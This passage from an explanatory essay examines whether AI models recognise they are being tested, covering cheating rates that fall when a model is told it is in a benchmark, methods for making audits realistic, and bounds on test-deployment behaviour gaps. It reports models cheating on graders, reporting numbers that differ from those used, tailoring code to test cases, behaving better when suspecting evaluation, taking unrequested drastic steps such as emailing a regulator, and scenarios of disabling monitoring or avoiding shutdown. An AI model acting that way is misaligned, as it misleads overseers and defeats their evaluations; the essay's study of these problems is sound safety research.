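The line cut the odds of a shortcut by a factor of about 6.8 for Fable 5.2 and about 1.2 for Fable 5.1. Four days earlier, peralice had written that current models lacked this kind of sensitivity. Fable 5.2 seemed to be the first to show it.

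The experiment was small and took a couple of days. Because runs were expensive, peralice tried only the most telling line from the earlier work, in a single environment. The post calls the findings "all very tentative". If each figure came from 100 runs (a number chosen only for illustration), the 95 percent margin of error on Fable 5.2's 27-point fall would be about 11 points, so the fall would be hard to attribute to luck. The margin on Fable 5.1's 4-point fall would be about 14 points, so that model might also have reacted to the line.

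It is also unclear what the line changed, because it reveals both that the model is in a benchmark and that the benchmark measures behaviour, which a model could take as a hint to behave well. A better comparison would include a line describing a benchmark of speed, and another requesting good behaviour without mentioning a benchmark.

On the other hand, the figures may understate the effect of the belief, because Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test in some runs without the line. Suppose it did so in half of them, and that it cheated 7 percent of the time whenever it suspected one. To reach 34 percent overall, it would have had to cheat in 61 percent of the other runs:

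0.5 × 7% + 0.5 × 61% = 34%.

That is close to Fable 5.1's rate. If the guess of one half is even roughly right, the newer model's lower rate of cheating might come more from suspicion of being tested than from better values, but nobody has measured that share.

Other results in the post give this idea some support. On a benchmark of honeypots that peralice's group was developing, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time on average, and almost never in most environments, while the next best model, Opus 5.5, cheated about 30 percent. When peralice looked closely at the remaining cases, the model had used numbers in its code that differed from the ones it reported, in ways that mattered to the solution. Before checking, peralice had wondered if Anthropic had solved the problem and these cases were mistakes by the automatic grader.

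Fable 5.2 also cheated on a programming task from TerminalBench 4.0 that was not designed as a honeypot. The task had flaws that a model could exploit, and peralice had raised the target score to make it hard to reach honestly. The model moved an unusual amount of work outside the part of the program that the test measured, and tailored its code to the test cases. Overall, peralice thought Fable 5.2 lied, overclaimed and exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did. An assistant that avoids only the traps it can recognise would behave this way.

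But this result comes from one task, and a model might also treat optimising for a benchmark as less serious than breaking an explicit rule. The post's original title called Fable 5.2 "Very, Very Paranoid". After a comment from another user, Tim Hua, peralice changed the title and was less sure that the description was true. The fall from 34 to 7 percent shows that the line changed the model's behaviour, but not that the model suspects tests everywhere.

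### Two figures for Claude Mythos 5.2

These findings also bear on Claude Mythos 5.2, because it and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Two published figures, 43% and 96%, measure different aspects of how Mythos 5.2 responds to tests.

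The 43 percent comes from the Anthropic audits described in the last section. As cheema explains, the judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means the readings of the model's activations contain no sign of test awareness. Scores of 2 to 5 mean the signs are weak, or that awareness is present but unconnected to anything the model does. Only scores of 6 or more count towards the 43 percent, and a transcript gets such a score only if the readings link the awareness to a concrete choice.

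*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports the 96 percent figure, which is the share of cases in which a pre-release version of the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model can consider this and reject it, or accept it and behave no differently. If the coding assistant wondered whether it was being tested, decided that the sender was probably an engineer and finished the repair, the session would count towards a figure like the 96 percent. It would count towards the 43 percent only if the suspicion had shaped one of the assistant's choices.

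The two teams used different scenarios and methods, and the UK team tested a pre-release version of the model. The difference of 53 percentage points between their figures is therefore not the share of cases in which the model noticed a test but ignored it.

The 43 percent comes closer to measuring an effect on behaviour, but it does not give the effect's direction or size. It would include both a transcript in which the model passed up a shortcut because it suspected a test and one in which it took a risk because nothing seemed real. cheema criticises Anthropic for publishing almost no estimate of how test awareness changes what Mythos 5.2 does. Under Anthropic's guidelines, Claude may notice tests but should behave the same way regardless, so the company needs that estimate to find out whether the model follows them. The score also depends on a judge's interpretation of the activations.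 To get a causal estimate, Anthropic would have to suppress the awareness in the same scenarios and see which choices changed.

The figure could also be too low if the tools miss some evaluation awareness. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*, which covered earlier models, lists among its limitations the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes.

A high rate of suspicion in tests does not mean that a model can distinguish them from deployment. If Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility of a test in 96 percent of tests and 80 percent of real sessions (the second figure is invented), its suspicion would be only weak evidence of a test, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2. A model that was equally suspicious in both settings might behave the same way in both, and its test results would then be a good guide to its behaviour in deployment, even if suspicion influenced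 every choice it made.

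## Whether tests can be made to look like deployment

If tests looked exactly like deployment, developers could worry much less about what a model believes, because the model cannot act on a difference it cannot detect. When the resemblance is imperfect, the same reasoning limits how much behaviour can differ. If the coding assistant's weights stay fixed, its behaviour in a session depends only on what it sees there and on chance. The probability that it deletes a file is then an average over the sessions it might see. This average can differ between tests and deployment only because some sessions are more likely in one than in the other, so the difference is at most the total variation distance between the two distributions of sessions. If that distance is 0.05, no action's probability can differ by more than 5 percentage points, so an assistant that deletes a file in 2 percent of tests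 would do so in at most 7 percent of real sessions.

What the assistant sees includes the replies to its own commands, so testers have to get those right too. The distance can also grow if the assistant combines evidence from several episodes, for example by keeping notes between sessions. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves that over m independent episodes with a distance of τ each, the total distance is at most

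1 − (1 − τ)^m.

For 20 episodes at a distance of 0.05 each, the limit is 0.64. The distance reaches that limit if 5 percent of tests contain a file name that never occurs in deployment, because 64 percent of runs of 20 tests contain the name at least once. The distance grows more slowly with weaker cues. If a cue appears in 55 percent of tests and 50 percent of deployment sessions, the distance after 20 episodes is only about 0.18.

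The distance between existing tests and deployment is far above 0.05. Under the earlier bell-curve assumption, the best model that Li and colleagues measured can flag 81 percent of tests while wrongly flagging 19 percent of real sessions. The distance is therefore at least 0.62, so the bound would allow an action to be 62 percentage points more common in deployment than in tests.

### What a failed detector shows

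That figure is only a minimum, because a better detector might find a larger distance. For the same reason, the distance may be large even when a detector fails.

Petri is an open-source tool in which one language model, the auditor, invents a scenario and simulates the user and the tools for the model under test. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) showed models pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the audit. In one set of audits, it was 66 percent when Claude Haiku 4.5 was both the tested model and the judge, and 3 percent when Claude Opus 4.7 filled both roles. Someone who had used only Haiku might have concluded that the audits passed for real sessions.

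Even Haiku's result suggests that the transcripts were distinguishable, since the audit would otherwise have won about half the time. Haiku seems to have noticed a difference but misread it, and a misread difference can still change how a model behaves.

Later judges may also detect simulations that earlier ones missed. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, the best judge picked out simulated coding sessions only 62 percent of the time when the tasks came from real use. When Ahlqvist and colleagues later recreated 50 real coding sessions with improved versions of Petri, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 identified the recreation more than 80 percent of the time. The two teams used different simulations and different sessions, so better judges may not fully explain the difference.

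### Training the information away

Santos-Grueiro proposes changing the model instead of the test. He uses the term "regime leakage" for cues that distinguish evaluation from deployment, and measures it by mutual information, the average amount that the observations reveal about the regime. His theorem states that

gap in expected loss ≤ B × √(2I),

where B is the largest possible loss and I is the mutual information in nats. If tests and deployment are equally likely, I can be at most 0.69. The bound becomes useless at 0.5, where it allows a gap of B. To keep the gap below 5 percent of B, I would have to be at most 0.00125.

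The paper's abstract describes this as a bound on information inside the model, but the proof concerns information in the interaction history. The argument carries over to the model's internal state, provided that everything affecting the action passes through that state. More seriously, the paper lets the loss depend on the regime, so the bound can fail. If a test is identical to deployment, I is zero, and an assistant that deletes the customer records will do so in both, but the loss is zero in the test and large in deployment. The theorem works if we calculate the loss the same way for both regimes, so it limits differences in behaviour, not differences in the harm that behaviour does.

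Santos-Grueiro's method, regime-blind fine-tuning, trains a probe to predict the regime from the model's last-layer activations. It also trains the model to do its task while making the probe fail. Santos-Grueiro tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using training data that tied an unwanted behavior to a cue. He gradually increased how strongly training pushed the model to make the probe fail.

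| Habit and cue | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing that the Earth is flat when the user believes it | Stopped only at the highest pressure | Stopped at moderate pressure, then returned |
| Writing insecure code when the year is 2026 | Never stopped | Stopped at moderate pressure, then returned |
| Revealing a memorised secret in debug mode | Stopped at high pressure, as the probe fell to chance | Stopped, returned, then stopped again |

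In the first experiment with Qwen, the probe's accuracy fell to chance at about half the pressure needed to stop the habit, so the model was evidently still using information that the probe could no longer detect. Santos-Grueiro suggests that where habits returned, the model may have found another way to encode the cue. He concludes that the method makes behaviour that depends on the regime harder to learn but does not rule it out.

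The experiments were also very simple. Santos-Grueiro judged each habit by giving a fixed prompt and searching the answer for certain strings, and the cues were stand-ins for the difference between tests and deployment. Removing information can also make an assistant worse at tasks that depend on it. For example, an assistant that could not represent the year would struggle with a leap-day bug.

### Rewriting tests

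Computer security has a similar problem, because malware often checks whether it is running in an analyst's sandbox and does nothing harmful if so. Analysts respond partly by removing the signs that reveal the sandbox, and testers of language models can try the same.

*It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs* describes an early attempt with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the scenarios, a company's managers want something that conflicts with the model's assigned goal, and the model discovers that it can switch off their monitoring. Claude estimated the probability that each scenario was a test and gave its reasons, which an editing model used to rewrite the scenario. The estimates started between 0.90 and 0.98, and combining several editing strategies lowered them only to between 0.80 and 0.90. Estimates for real prompts were mostly between 0.1 and 0.35. Further rewriting changed the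 scenarios so much that they no longer worked as tests. The author adds in the comments that Claude stopped suspecting a test when the editor could remove the conflict between goals, but the test needed that conflict.

In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite 371 role-playing scenarios to make them more natural. It wrote seven versions of each, and they kept the one that a probe rated most like deployment. The share of prompts that the probe classified as deployment rose from 14.8 to 26.4 percent, so nearly three-quarters still looked like tests to it. Even so, across the six models tested, deceptive answers fell by an average of 25 percentage points, while honest answers and refusals each rose by about 13.

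The models behaved better when the prompts looked more real, which is the reverse of what developers usually fear. But the rewriting may have changed the task. One original scenario tells the model to play an employee who wants to spread rumours about a colleague called Emily, and asks for the employee's next line at lunch. In the rewritten version, a user who is competing with Emily asks for advice on how to do it. Lying fits the role the model was given in the original, but the rewrite gives it no role to play. Xiong and colleagues checked all the rewrites by hand to confirm that they kept the original intent, but the change from acting to advising could change a model's answers even if it never considers whether it is being tested.

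### Building tests from real usage

Another approach is to start from real sessions. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. On debugging tasks with an impossible requirement, this raised the average realism win rate from 4.6 to 32.8 percent. In another scenario, where the model learned that it would be shut down and had a chance to prevent it, the win rate stayed near zero because the task itself looked like a test. Rewriting that scenario raised the rate to 15 percent, and adding the real materials raised it only to 19.3 percent.

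Ahlqvist and colleagues tried two further improvements. In the first, a copy of the tested model criticises drafts of the auditor's next move and picks the one that looks most like deployment. This raised the win rate from 10 to 26 percent for Sonnet 4.6 and from 2 to 7 percent for Opus 4.8. In the second, the tested model runs inside a real coding tool, such as Claude Code, instead of an imitation. Combining the two gave the best results on their coding audits, but the highest win rates were still far below 50 percent.

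The more realistic audits also revealed different faults. Sonnet 4.6 tended to refuse openly harmful requests in ordinary audits, but it went along with harm more often in the realistic audits, where the harm was hidden in routine work. GPT-5.5 showed less worrying behaviour in the realistic audits. Much of its worrying behaviour in ordinary audits was drastic steps that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator, and the realistic audits did not create the situations that led to them. But greater realism also made the audits drift from their instructions, especially with GPT-5.5, so a lower rate of bad behaviour could mean that an audit no longer tested for it.

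*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* avoids most of this invention. OpenAI's researchers take the beginning of a real conversation, have the new model write the next reply, and check that reply for misbehaviour, much as in the earlier example of replayed logs. When they had GPT-5.2 classify finished transcripts, it labelled 5.38 percent of those from real use as evaluations, and at least 98.9 percent of those from each group of traditional tests. On this and two other measures of test awareness, the rates for simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates for real ones. OpenAI concludes that models do not seem able to distinguish simulated conversations from real ones. The result is good evidence that the obvious cues are gone, but a detector that labels both groups as tests about equally often might still tell them apart in a direct comparison.

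The simulations also gave useful forecasts. When the frequency of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, they predicted the direction of change correctly 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, they did no better overall than assuming that every kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator and behaves as though it had searched the web. The simulations predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute this mainly to differences between their simulated environment and the real one, so using a real conversation was not enough to make the test realistic.

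Developers can use real traffic to check other tests too. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares safety evaluations with deployment by how often a model called Beam mentions being tested in each. The rates were similar except in tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. This comparison is easy to make, but it misses any suspicion the model does not express.

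### Histories, tools and consequences

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one session, and the results depend on files, servers and other people's work. Small differences from deployment can add up over a session that long. If 300 calls each had an independent distance of 0.01, the total distance could reach 0.95.

Testers could avoid these differences by connecting an unreleased model to live systems, but the model could then do the damage they are trying to predict. OpenAI's researchers therefore had GPT-5.4 imitate the tools. They gave it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool calls and read-only access to the network. Simulated continuations won 49.5 percent of comparisons with real ones, up from 11.6 percent without these resources. This is a strong result for coding sessions, but the judge was also based on GPT-5.4, and a stronger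 model might notice more.

Long sessions are difficult to test by replay because a replay usually tests only the next reply. Simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve the researchers' forecasts, but a plan that takes fifty turns to carry out would not show up in a single reply. The earlier replies in a replay also come from a previous model, whose style can affect how real the session looks.

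A replay that stops at the first dangerous command does not have to simulate what that command would do. It is harder to find enough real sessions in which the consequences could be serious. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Testers can search for dangerous situations, but if they include too many, the danger becomes a cue that the session is a test. Danger would raise some suspicion in deployment too. Kissane and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated real chats with harmful requests as less realistic than ordinary coding sessions.

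### The cost of missing a trigger

Srivastava's main theorem shows how much a remaining difference can matter. It compares a safe model with an unsafe one that gives exactly the same outputs except when an input contains a certain trigger. The trigger appears in a share ε of test inputs and a share δ of deployment inputs, and L is the difference in average loss between inputs with the trigger and inputs without it. After m tests, an evaluator's worst-case expected error in estimating the risk of deployment is at least

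(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)^m.

Suppose L is 1 and the trigger is access to a live payment system, which appears in 1 in 10,000 test inputs and half of deployment inputs. The probability that 1,000 tests all miss it is 0.9999^1000, or about 0.905. The error is therefore at least 0.125 × 0.905, or about 0.11. To find the trigger with 95 percent probability, the evaluator needs ln 20 / 0.0001 tests, or about 30,000.

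The bound is conservative. Even if the evaluator knows that the risk is either 0 or 0.5, the best estimate when no test has shown harm is about 0.24, which is wrong by roughly a quarter whichever model is being tested. The worst-case expected error is then about 0.24, twice the theorem's minimum.

The theorem assumes that the evaluator draws test inputs independently, sees only the model's outputs and cannot obtain inputs from deployment. It also assumes that the unsafe model shows no sign of being unsafe when the trigger is absent. Srivastava points out that the result covers the worst case and does not show that ordinary trained models behave this way. A real model that misbehaves around payment systems might also misbehave around invoices, which would give the evaluator more chances to notice the misbehavior.

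The assumption about deployment inputs matters most. If half of them contain the trigger, five chosen at random will include it at least once 97 percent of the time. This is a strong reason to build tests from real usage, because a few real inputs can be as useful as thousands of invented ones. Using real inputs doesn't help if the trigger is something a replay leaves out, or a tool that users will get only after the new model's release.

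Srivastava proves that choosing each test input in light of earlier answers cannot help an evaluator find the trigger much faster if the trigger inputs are scattered at random among all possible inputs. But then the trigger is on average as rare in deployment as in tests, so it does less harm. Srivastava uses cryptography to construct a trigger that is common in deployment and practically impossible to find in tests. The deployment environment holds a secret key for producing trigger inputs, and the model can recognise them. This describes a deliberately planted backdoor much better than it describes an assistant that has learned what real offices look like.

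### Behaving alike in both regimes

Developers could instead aim for a model that behaves the same way whether or not it believes it is being tested. Such a model could recognise every test without making the results misleading.

Realism and consistency reduce the same gap in different ways. If the regime affects the assistant's behaviour only through a yes-or-no belief that it is in a test, then

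gap in behaviour = difference in how often it holds the belief × effect of the belief.

Suppose, for illustration, that the assistant believes it is being tested in 81 percent of tests and 19 percent of real sessions, and that this belief lowers its rate of cheating by 27 points, as one added line did for Claude Fable 5.2. It would then cheat about 17 points more often in deployment than in tests. This gap is the 62-point difference in how often it holds the belief, multiplied by the belief's effect on cheating, so halving either would halve the gap. More realistic tests reduce the difference in belief, but testers have to keep improving them as models get better at detecting tests. Behaving more consistently, whether or not the assistant believes it is being tested, reduces the belief's effect, and if that consistency could be made to last, better detection would matter less.

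A model can behave consistently across tests and deployment and still take its circumstances into account. If someone truthfully tells the assistant that a database is a disposable copy, it can reasonably delete it, whether in a test or in deployment. It is dangerous for the assistant to delete a database because it has guessed that nothing in the session is real. A consistent model can still behave badly. An assistant that cheats in 30 percent of sessions, in tests and deployment alike, is consistent, but tests would at least reveal the cheating.

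The main difficulty is verifying that a model is consistent. Developers can change what it believes about the regime and see whether its behaviour changes, but they normally do this inside tests, which the model may also recognise. In Kissane and colleagues' experiments, Sonnet 4.5's rate of cheating did not change significantly as the audits became more realistic, which is what we would expect from a consistent model. But the researchers point out that a model might change its behaviour only when it is at least 99 percent sure of its regime, and a judge could still identify their best audits about two-thirds of the time.

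Developers can check more directly by comparing a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour after release. OpenAI's researchers applied the same graders to simulated and real conversations and found that their forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low. Such a comparison can reveal a common fault and show developers which tests to improve. But it comes too late if the first sign of a difference is a serious failure, such as an assistant deleting a company's only copy of its customer records.
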